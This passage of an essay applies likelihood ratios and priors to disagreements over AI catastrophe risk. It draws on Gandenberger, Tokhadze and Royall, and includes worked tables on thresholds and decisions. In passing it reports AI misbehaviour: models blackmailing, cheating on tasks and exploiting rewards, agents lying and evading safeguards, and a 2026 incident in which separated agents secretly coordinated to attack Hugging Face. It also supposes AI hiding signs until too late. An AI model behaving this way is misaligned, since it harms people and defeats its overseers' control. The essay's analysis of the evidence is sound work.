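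Individuals do sometimes change their estimates a lot. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reports going up from 3.38% in about a year, which multiplies the odds by 6. If the year's events caused the whole change, Robins must think they were six times as likely if AI is going to cause doom as if it isn't. A defender of the essay could reply that this figure comes from Robins's own framework. But the ratio is not near 1, and other people can ask which events produced it and whether they agree.

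### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

Evidence that both sides predict is a problem for both, but critics often present it as a fault in the pessimists' theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make this charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They ask for a theory of how training works that makes testable predictions about present systems, not for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares, instead of making such predictions, have explained each new development after it happened.

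Barnett and colleagues also write that millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting to kill everyone, although they think the theory would most naturally predict visible plots. This argument is hard to reconcile with the first complaint, because the absence of visible plots is evidence against the theory only if the theory predicted them, which would make it falsifiable.

Their best-known comparison is with a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The colleague might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and we rightly dismiss the second idea unless we have specific evidence for it. But cookies are about equally probable under both hypotheses, so our dismissal rests on the low prior we give to poisoners. The dispute is over whether hostile AI deserves an equally low prior.

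The argument over existing misbehaviour is more informative. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of models blackmailing people, cheating on programming tasks and praising Hitler, and say that these fit a theory of "alien drives" better than the theory that it is easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is recognisably human, so it fits "human drives" better still. Both could be right, since the cases may fit human drives best, alien drives less well and easy niceness worst.

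Correctly predicting that AI systems would misbehave also does little to support a hypothesis if everyone expected them to. A commenter on the essay pointed to a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Anyone who knew of such cases could have predicted that later systems would exploit badly designed rewards, whether or not they expected AI to cause extinction.

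Some pessimists and their defenders answer the charge by saying that the argument is logical, and that the behaviour they fear will appear only in very capable systems. That is a fair reason for not having evidence yet, but it isn't itself evidence. Others say that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, you can be sure that a strong chess program will beat you without being able to predict its moves. Critics answer that an astronomer who predicts an impact can also say where the asteroid will be next week. And our confidence in the chess program rests on its long record of wins, whereas we have no record of contests with superintelligence.

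A better reply is that whether a hypothesis is falsifiable depends on which rival it is compared with. One defender imagined a dog in a burning room. Saying the fire will kill the dog is a risky prediction compared with expecting the fire to go out, but not compared with expecting it to grow and somehow spare the dog. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), Scott Alexander recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome simple mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two. Alexander expected them to, and they did. This favours Alexander's view of AI progress over Pinker's, but it does not favour catastrophe over the view that the same progress will end well. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. If they were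 wrong, that would count more against their timing than against their view of what such AI would do.

### Sharp theories and vague ones

In another exchange on LessWrong, a pessimist expected AI "to look great, until it explodes". An AI researcher objected that a theory that allows anything before the explosion should lose credibility relative to one that makes detailed predictions. The pessimist replied that the two of them would probably predict the same things in the short term, and so earn equal credit.

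The answer depends on how much probability the pessimist's theory assigns to each outcome. The table gives invented probabilities for how models will behave over the next year.

| Models' behaviour | Detailed theory of safe AI | Anything can happen, then doom | Looks good, then doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly obedient | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Mixed | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Mostly disobedient | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

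A year in which models are mostly obedient favours the detailed theory over "anything can happen" by a factor of 2.4, and five such years in a row, if independent, would favour it by a factor of about 80. This is because "anything can happen" assigned two thirds of its probability to outcomes that did not occur. Had models been mostly disobedient, the evidence would have favoured "anything can happen" by a factor of nearly 7. The odds between "looks good, then doom" and the detailed theory stay the same however many years pass.

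Pessimists can't move freely from the middle column to the last one after seeing the results. Suppose they originally gave equal weight to "looks good" and to a version on which trouble would be obvious, and that the second version gave obedient models only a 0.1 chance. Their overall chance of an obedient year was then 0.45, so the first one favours the detailed theory by a factor of 0.8/0.45, or about 1.8. Further obedient years bring the total closer to 2 but never past it, because the pessimists' weight shifts almost entirely to "looks good", which began with half of it. If "looks good" had begun with a hundredth, the total could have approached 100. Good behaviour can therefore count heavily against pessimists who did not expect it, though it hardly counts against those who did.

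It matters what pessimists expected, and the two sides remember this differently. The researcher argued that if human goals are very hard to specify, it should have been hard to get GPT-4 to help people, and it wasn't. Another participant, who was more worried, said they would have correctly predicted GPT-4's behaviour if someone had described its training to them in 2019, but nobody can check this without a written forecast. A third thought the comparison was misconceived, because a theory about Go shouldn't lose credit for failing to predict chess moves. That is reasonable if the theory makes no predictions about present systems, but then its supporters can't cite misbehaviour in those systems as evidence for it.

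### Agreeing on the signs beforehand

To address this, the LessWrong essay proposes that supporters of rival frameworks should agree in advance on a precursor, an observable event that would have to come before the catastrophe. One suggested precursor is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power on its own. Besides agreeing that the precursor is necessary, people have to agree on which way it should shift their beliefs. Otherwise they might still draw opposite conclusions from it, as they did from the exploits.

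Suppose both sides accept that this has a 40% chance of happening by 2030 if the alignment framework is right and a 4% chance if its rival is. Seeing it would favour the alignment framework by a factor of 10, and not seeing it would favour the rival by a factor of 0.96/0.6, or 1.6. If secrecy means they expect to detect only half of such cases, seeing one would still favour the alignment framework by 10, but seeing none would favour the rival by only about 1.2. Neither side needs to reveal a prior, or even have one, to agree on these ratios. This method can't help with a scenario like the one in *AI 2027*, in which the AI deliberately leaves no sign until it is too late.

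A date alone isn't enough either. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025, but admitted to not knowing how to define "basically". People could therefore dispute whether almost any outcome met the condition.

The events of 2026 would have made good precursors. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a retrospective on the book, recounts that Anthropic's Mythos model turned out to have hacking abilities on the level of a nation state, and that Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, an effort to head off a security crisis. This is close to the essay's invented example and can be read in the same two ways. A few months later, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

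The models' ability to carry out that attack separates the rival views very little, because expert assessments and benchmarks had already led people to expect it of the best models (Barry 2026, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*). The way the agents organised themselves was much less expected. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. The investigation found that 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had managed to communicate, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

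An observation that surprises a worried researcher is not necessarily evidence against worry, since it may have been even less probable on the rival view. In the LessWrong exchange, one pessimist had predicted that training on human feedback would start to fail in systems that act independently and understand their own situation. The attack seems to support that prediction, but we can at best rank the likelihoods, because the pessimist gave no date or probability and nobody on the other side said how surprised they would be.

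### Agreement through science, and the time it takes

Cotra sees science as a way of reaching such agreements on a larger scale. In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares science to a court, which makes jurors ignore some good evidence, such as a defendant's shifty manner. Scientists also exclude evidence that a perfect reasoner would use. This slows them down, but it lets people who will never share priors "at least agree about where the giant likelihood ratios lie". Cotra therefore has some sympathy with Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on speculative probabilities, despite thinking they are quite wrong about the risk.

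AI may advance too quickly for scientists to reach a consensus on its risks in time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and scientists took roughly another eighty years to reach a consensus. AI research can be out of date within months. METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down slightly. When it tried to test tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to risk having to do their usual tasks without AI.

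If each year of research on some question about misalignment yielded a likelihood ratio of 2, it would take five years to reach Royall's benchmark of 32 for strong evidence. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double 15 times in those five years, and researchers would have gathered most of their evidence on systems tens or thousands of times less capable than the ones they wanted to know about.

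Cotra is still fairly hopeful. People no longer argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision. Researchers now have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards, and plenty of easy experiments left to do. Cotra thinks consensus might form as quickly as AI advances.

Faster research might produce evidence on questions such as how often agents deceive their users, or whether a remedy that works on one generation of models works on the next, because each new model is another chance to test a forecast. But it can't produce a large likelihood ratio between two theories that predict the same result for every experiment anyone can run before any catastrophe.

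## From favouring to belief and action

Suppose researchers find a large likelihood ratio between two hypotheses about AI. Someone who has declined to give either hypothesis a probability must still decide whether to believe one over the other, and what to do about it. The ratio lets them answer only Royall's question about what the evidence supports. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger argues that they cannot get from the ratio to a belief with any rule such as "believe H1 over H2 once the ratio reaches 1,000".

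### The ticket machine

In *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist* (2014), Gandenberger argues that a complete method for science must include good norms of commitment, which are rules about which hypotheses to accept or rely on. He sets out minimal requirements for such a norm and offers a proof that no norm based purely on likelihoods can meet them. In *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* (2016), he concludes that likelihoods also can't guide action without priors.

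Tokhadze quotes minimal comparative proportionalism, a principle from the 2016 paper that Gandenberger thinks every likelihoodist should accept. According to this principle, there is some number r, greater than 1, such that for any two hypotheses H1 and H2, a rational person believes H1 over H2, at least to some degree, if their total evidence favours H1 by a factor of r or more. The principle is very weak, since r could be a trillion. It is also hard to avoid if a rule for belief is based only on likelihood ratios, because such a rule has to treat two pairs of hypotheses alike if their ratios are the same. A ratio that is enough to justify believing one hypothesis over the other in one pair is therefore enough in every pair. If no ratio were ever enough, nobody could use the rule to decide what to believe.

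The rest of the argument is a counterexample that works against any value of r. Tokhadze gives a simple version. A machine contains ten tickets, numbered 0 to 9, and each time it runs, it selects some, all or none of them. It may select at random, with a 50% chance for each ticket, or it may follow a fixed rule that selects the same tickets every time. On the first run, it selects tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8.

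If the machine is random, the probability of that exact selection is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. If exactly these tickets had to come up, the probability is 1. The evidence therefore favours "exactly these tickets had to come up" over "random" by 1,024 to 1, and anyone whose r is 1,024 or less should believe that the machine was bound to select them. But the same would have happened with any other selection, so they could have known before switching the machine on that they would end up believing it was rigged.

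Choosing a larger r doesn't help, because someone can build a machine with more tickets. With 20 tickets the ratio is already over a million, and for any r, 2ⁿ is greater than r once the number of tickets n is large enough.

Adding priors shows what went wrong. Suppose you initially think the machine is as likely to be random as fixed, and that all 1,024 fixed selections are equally probable. The prior odds of "exactly these tickets" against "random" are then 1 to 1,024, and the first run raises them to 1 to 1. It also rules out the other 1,023 fixed selections, so the probability of "random" is still 50%. Despite the huge likelihood ratio, you have learned only which selection the machine makes if it is fixed, not whether it is fixed.

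The demon hypothesis raised a similar problem for the law of likelihood as an account of evidence. Gandenberger, however, accepts the law and objects only to the step from evidence to belief.

### Must an account of evidence guide belief?

A likelihoodist can't rule out the comparison by restricting the law of likelihood to hypotheses within one statistical model, as *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’* (2015) does. A single model can describe the ticket machine, with ten parameters that give each ticket's chance of selection. If all ten are one half, the machine is random. If four are 1 and six are 0, the machine must select exactly those four tickets. In the discussion under *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, Gandenberger made the same point about Royall's trick deck by describing a model that covers every possible composition of the deck.

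In that discussion, Michael Lew eventually accepted that one card favours the trick deck by a factor of 52, but added that "52 times nothing is nothing". Lew argued that the law of likelihood doesn't tell anyone what to infer, and that this is no more a flaw than a bicycle's inability to fly. To reach a conclusion, you also have to consider prior probabilities and how reliable the experiment was. This is a reasonable defence of the law, but the "nothing" that Lew multiplies by 52 looks very much like a prior probability.

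Mayo, who rejects the law, also denies that a theory of statistical evidence should tell us what to believe. We may know that a claim is true and still think a particular test of it was terrible.

In *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications*, Gandenberger (2015) says we would like a method that respects what the data mean as evidence, guides belief or action directly, and uses only inputs that have a basis in evidence. In his view, classical statistics fails the first requirement, likelihoodism fails the second, and Bayesian methods fail the third because they need priors. He would give up the third, and recommends wider use of Bayesian methods even though priors are hard to choose. People who decline to give a probability of AI catastrophe are usually least willing to give up the third requirement.

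### Tokhadze's variable threshold

Tokhadze thinks that likelihoodists can get some guidance without giving up likelihoodism. He distinguishes the claim that every pair of hypotheses has a sufficient likelihood ratio from the claim that one ratio is sufficient for all pairs. The first may be true even if the second is false, just as everyone has a birthday but no single day is everyone's birthday. The ticket machine refutes only the second claim.

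If the threshold can vary, we can set it for the ten-ticket machine between 1,024 and 2²⁰ (about a million). One run then isn't enough for us to believe that the machine is fixed. If a second run selects the same four tickets, the ratio reaches 2²⁰, and we should believe that the machine is fixed. If the second run selects different tickets, the machine can't be following a rule that always selects the same ones.

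What determines the threshold? Tokhadze answers with the odds form of Bayes' theorem. H1 is more probable than H2 after the evidence if

likelihood ratio × P(H1)/P(H2) > 1

so the threshold is the reciprocal of the ratio of the priors. In the skin disease example, the prior odds were 1 to 9,999, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed 9,999. One positive test gives a ratio of only 19. Three independent positive tests give 6,859, which still isn't enough, and four give about 130,000, which is.

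This doesn't refute Gandenberger's conclusion that likelihoods can't guide belief without priors, because a threshold that depends on the ratio of the priors is not based on likelihoods alone. Tokhadze accepts that knowing only that some threshold exists for every pair of hypotheses doesn't help anyone decide what to believe, and he describes his proposal as only "broadly" likelihoodist. But he disputes that anyone who wants guidance must adopt subjective priors.

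Tokhadze proposes settling for comparative belief, the belief that H1 is more probable than H2, without a credence in either. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested in 1990 that scientists without priors could compare hypotheses this way. To form a comparative belief, you need to know roughly how plausible H1 is compared with H2, but not how plausible either is compared with all other hypotheses. Tokhadze thinks scientists can often judge the relative plausibility of two hypotheses by comparing how simple they are, how much they explain and how well they have predicted other results.

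We can sometimes judge which hypothesis is more probable without using numbers. If H1 was at least as plausible as H2 to begin with, and the evidence is more likely under H1, then H1 is now more probable than H2. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020) study comparisons of this kind in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*.

### Brain scans and the fine-tuned universe

Tokhadze's favourable example comes from neuroscience. Most people think you should hit a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. But most object to pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley, even though this would also kill one person and save five. One hypothesis is that people answer differently because the idea of pushing someone provokes more emotion. Another is that they apply a single moral rule to both cases, which permits hitting the switch but forbids pushing.

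In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas of both kinds. Personal dilemmas, such as the one on the bridge, produced more activity in regions associated with automatic emotional responses, while impersonal ones produced more in regions associated with conscious reasoning. These results are more likely under the emotion hypothesis, because the single-rule hypothesis doesn't explain why the two kinds of dilemma would involve such different mental processes.

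Nobody can say how probable the emotion hypothesis is after the scans, because its prior is unclear and some third explanation might predict the scans much better. Tokhadze argues that we can still reasonably think the emotion hypothesis more probable than the single-rule hypothesis, because the likelihood ratio is larger than any advantage the single-rule hypothesis had before the scans.

The conclusion depends on both ratios, but he gives no figure for either. If "roughly equally plausible" allows the emotion hypothesis to have started out half as plausible as its rival, the scans must be more than twice as probable under the emotion hypothesis for it to end up more plausible. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the scans merely being more probable under that hypothesis.

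The method fails in Tokhadze's other example. Some constants of physics seem to have exactly the values that life requires, and small changes to them would have left the universe without stars or planets. One hypothesis is that God chose the values. Another is that there are a vast number of universes with different values, and we are inevitably in one that allows life. If we would be about equally likely to find such values under either hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is about 1, so whichever hypothesis seemed more plausible beforehand still does.

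People disagree completely about which hypothesis is stranger. Some philosophers think it would be very strange if we lived in one of countless universes, while most people who don't believe in God would find a universe with God in it stranger. Tokhadze concludes that there seems to be no neutral way to compare the two, and accepts that such cases are common in philosophy and science. He claims only that likelihoods can guide comparative belief in many cases.

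### Is "roughly equally plausible" a prior?

A claim about how plausible one hypothesis is relative to another is a claim about priors. It is weaker than a credence unless the two hypotheses cover all the possibilities, in which case the ratio of their plausibilities fixes both credences. Someone who refuses to give a probability for "AI training is misalignment-prone", but says it is about as plausible as its negation, has given it a probability of about 50%.

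If other possibilities remain, the claim is much weaker. Two incompatible hypotheses can be equally plausible at 40% each or at one in a million each. A credal set can represent someone who has only this comparative view. Each member gives H1 and H2 the same credence, and across the set that credence ranges from just above 0 to 50%. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of H1, every member makes H1 six times as probable as H2. The probability of H1 still ranges from just above 0 to about 86%, but that of H2 is now at most about 14%, so the person has learned something definite without ever having a specific credence in either hypothesis.

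Tokhadze's proposal helps people who refuse to give a probability because they can't list all the alternatives, since they don't have to say anything about possibilities nobody has thought of. It does less for people who agree with Sober that priors need backing from frequencies or a well-tested theory, because a ratio of priors needs the same backing.

Simplicity and explanatory power might provide other backing, but people who describe the world differently may disagree about which hypothesis is simpler. The prior odds can also depend on how you divide up the hypotheses. If someone considers the misalignment-prone hypothesis about as plausible as the intended-aims hypothesis, the prior odds are 1 to 1. If they instead split the misalignment-prone hypothesis into its open and concealing versions, and consider each about as plausible as the intended-aims hypothesis, the odds become 2 to 1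 in favour of the misalignment-prone hypothesis. Judging ratios doesn't avoid this familiar problem with spreading belief evenly, though it may limit the effect to a factor of two or three.

Among hypotheses about AI, the two trends in METR's time horizons are most like the brain-imaging example. In early 2025 the seven-month trend had the longer record, and the four-month trend fitted the most recent models. A careful reader could have thought one of them two or three times as plausible as the other, but would have had difficulty justifying a factor of a hundred. The 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026 favours the faster trend by a factor of about 6 to 12, so even someone who started out thinking the slower trend three times as plausible should now find the faster one more probable.

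Theories that AI ends in catastrophe and theories that it ends well are more like the God and multiverse hypotheses. Where both predict what we have seen so far, the likelihood ratio is near 1, and people disagree about which is simpler or more natural. The misalignment-prone and intended-aims hypotheses are in between. Researchers can find tests on which these two hypotheses differ, but the likelihood ratio depends on the weights within each hypothesis, and people who study the same models still disagree about which was more plausible beforehand.

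### What a weak commitment buys

People who can't agree on a ratio of priors may still agree on limits to it. Suppose everyone in a dispute accepts that neither hypothesis was more than ten times as plausible as the other, so the prior odds are between 1:10 and 10:1. The table shows what they could conclude from different likelihood ratios. The last column gives the probability of H1, assuming that either H1 or H2 is true.

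| Likelihood ratio for H1 | Lowest odds on H1 | Highest odds on H1 | Probability of H1 against H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1:5 | 20:1 | 17% to 95% |
| 6 | 3:5 | 60:1 | 38% to 98% |
| 12 | 6:5 | 120:1 | 55% to 99% |
| 40 | 4:1 | 400:1 | 80% to 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 100:1 | 10,000:1 | 99% to 99.99% |

With a ratio of 1,000, even the person most opposed to H1 now considers it a hundred times as probable as H2. With a ratio of 6, people can still disagree about which hypothesis is more probable. The ratio must exceed 10 to guarantee that everyone considers H1 more probable, and reach 990 to guarantee that everyone puts H1 at 99% or more.

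The highest odds in the range always remain 100 times the lowest. But the range of probabilities shrinks, because odds of 100:1 and 10,000:1 both put H1 close to certainty. This is how people with bounded odds escape belief inertia. A vacuous credal set has no lowest odds, so some of its members still give H1 a low probability after any amount of evidence.

This method also avoids the faults of discarding priors that predicted the evidence badly. People choose the limits before they see the evidence, and the result doesn't depend on the order in which they learn things. Several weak findings can add up. If each independent finding favours H1 by a factor of 2, four are enough for everyone within the limits to consider H1 more probable, and ten bring them all to at least 99% confidence in it.

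The choice of limits is still a substantive commitment. Someone whose way of describing the world makes H1 ten bits simpler than H2 starts with prior odds of 1,024 to 1 and won't accept a limit of 10 to 1. Limits wide enough to include prior odds from 1:1,024 to 1,024:1 require a likelihood ratio above 1,024 before everyone agrees which hypothesis is more probable, and above about 101,000 before everyone gives it at least 99% probability. The limits must also fit the hypotheses, as the ticket machine shows. If you apply prior odds of 1:10 to 10:1 to "exactly these tickets had to come up" after seeing the tickets, a single run will persuade you that the machine is rigged.

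When people can't agree on limits for the prior odds, they can instead work out which prior odds would support a given conclusion. A likelihood ratio of 6 makes H1 more probable than H2 for everyone whose prior odds on H1 were better than 1 to 6. Many readers could tell whether theirs were without being able to say what their prior odds were.

### The prior hidden in a cut-off

People often have to act before they know what to believe. They might adopt a rule such as "take precautions against H1 only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 8", using Royall's benchmark for fairly strong evidence. The rule doesn't specify a prior, but we can work out which prior would justify it.

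Suppose that H1 and H2 are the only possibilities that matter. Wrongly ignoring H1 costs 100, a needless precaution costs 1, and the right choice costs nothing in either case. If you ignore H1, the expected cost is 100 × P(H1|E). If you take the precaution, it is 1 × P(H2|E). The precaution therefore has the lower expected cost when

P(H1|E) / P(H2|E) > 1/100

The odds after the evidence equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds, so this becomes

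likelihood ratio > (1/100) / prior odds

If the cut-off on the right is 8, the prior odds must be 1/800. A person who acts only at ratios above 8 behaves exactly like someone who began with a credence of about 0.12% in H1. The table gives the priors implied by some other rules, assuming the same costs.

| Rule for taking the precaution | Implied prior odds on H1 | Implied credence in H1 |
|---|---|---|
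| Only if the evidence favours H1 by more than 32 | 1:3,200 | 0.03% |
| Only if it favours H1 by more than 8 | 1:800 | 0.12% |
| If it favours H1 at all | 1:100 | 1% |
| Unless it favours H2 by 8 or more | 1:12.5 | 7.4% |

The second rule and the last both require a ratio of 8, which is fairly strong evidence, but one requires it of danger before anyone takes precautions and the other of safety before anyone stops taking them. The priors behind the two rules differ by a factor of 64. Arguments about who should bear the burden of proof on AI risk are therefore partly arguments about priors, even if nobody mentions a probability.

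With even prior odds, the cut-off would be 1/100, so the precaution would be worth taking unless the evidence favoured H2 by a factor of 100 or more. If you gave H1 a credence of 3%, the cut-off would be about a third. When the harm is a hundred times as large as the cost of preventing it, waiting for "fairly strong evidence" makes sense only if you already considered H1 very improbable.

Nobody can justify the same cut-off for every decision, either. Suppose that another precaution against H1 would cause a loss of 10 if it turned out to be needless. A cut-off of 8 for this precaution implies prior odds of 1:80, ten times the odds it implied for the first, so no single prior justifies using 8 for both.

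The cut-off limits how often the rule leads to needless precautions. If H2 is true, the chance of a ratio of 8 or more for H1 is at most 1 in 8. A defender of the rule could cite this limit, but it doesn't cover the more harmful mistake of omitting a precaution that is needed. Suppose a test gives a warning with probability 0.9 if H1 is true and 0.1 if H2 is true. If you take the precaution only after a warning, your expected loss is 10 if H1 is true and 0.1 if H2 is true. If you always take it, the losses are 0 and 1. Following the test increases your expected loss by 10 if H1 is true and reduces it by 0.9 if H2 is true, so it is better only if you consider H1 much less probable than H2.

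Another defence is to reject expected costs and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, which requires no prior. Here that would mean always taking the precaution, because its worst outcome costs 1 rather than 100. You would take it whatever the evidence showed, so there would be no point in collecting evidence.

### Acting without an exact prior

The cut-off of 8 implies precise prior odds if the evidence could have any strength. But the warning test has only two results, with ratios of 9 and 1/9, so the same policy is best for many different priors. Following the test has the lowest expected cost for anyone whose prior odds on H1 are between 1:900 and about 1:11. Below that range the precaution isn't worth taking even after a warning, and above it the precaution is worth taking even without one. People whose prior odds differ by a factor of 80 could therefore agree on what to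 do.

Some choices require no prior because they are better whichever hypothesis is true. Narayanan and Kapoor look for such policies. If one exists and has few drawbacks, people can support it without comparing the hypotheses' probabilities. They still need to compare probabilities when a precaution helps under one hypothesis and does harm under the other, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI models might.

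It may also be best to wait for more evidence. Lew suggested that evidence has a "mutability", meaning how easily one more observation could overturn it. Gandenberger replied that this doesn't change what past observations support, but may affect whether we should collect more data before deciding. If the ticket machine is random, a second run has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of selecting the same tickets as the first, so almost anyone who cares about the answer should run it again. With AI, waiting a year for another measurement could be harmful if H1 is true, and how much that matters again depends on how plausible H1 was to begin with.

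Comparative belief can also be too little to act on. Suppose the evidence leaves H1 a hundred times as probable as H2, but a third hypothesis, under which the precaution is also needless, has a probability of 99.9%. H1 then has a probability of just under 0.1%. With a loss of 100 for omitting the precaution when it's needed and 1 for taking it when it isn't, the precaution isn't worth taking. The odds between H1 and H2 justify a decision only if the other possibilities wouldn't change it. This is often true for narrow questions, such as which of two tests to run first, but seldom for questions such as whether to pause AI development.

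### Leaving the priors to the reader

Perhaps researchers should publish only likelihood ratios and leave belief and action to others, as *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* argues. It draws support from writers who otherwise agreed on little. Fisher complained that the rival methods of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, which are designed to control errors in repeated decisions, might suit industry but were useless to scientists. The Bayesian I. J. Good thought Bayesians should also want to see graphs of the likelihoods, because they know priors vary from person to person.

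This division of labour makes good sense because the organisation that measures a model is rarely the one that decides what to do about it, and the two may have different information and face different consequences. If METR published only its own posterior probabilities, a reader with a different prior would have to work backwards to find out how much the data had changed them.

But a likelihood ratio on its own is easy to misread, because many readers who are told of "strong evidence" for something will conclude that it is probably true. Royall insisted that a positive test is always evidence for a disease, even if the disease is so rare that the patient is probably well. John Byrd, arguing with Lew, said that methods which leave out the chance of error should carry a warning label, like a pack of cigarettes. A suitable warning for likelihood ratios would be a table like the one for bounded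 odds, showing what readers with different priors should conclude.

Researchers have to make some judgements themselves rather than leave them all to the reader. They choose which hypotheses to compare and when to name them. If a hypothesis is broad, they have to weight its versions or show how the likelihood ratio changes with the weights.

A minister who declines to give a probability to rapid AI progress must still decide whether to prepare for it. Suppose that the costs are again 100 and 1, that the two trends are the only possibilities that matter, and that METR's time horizons favour the faster one by a factor of 12. Doing nothing then has the lower expected cost only if the prior odds on the faster trend were 1 to 1,200 or lower. A minister who does nothing may dispute the costs or the likelihood ratio, or may have thought the faster trend that implausible, and officials can ask for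 the reasons.
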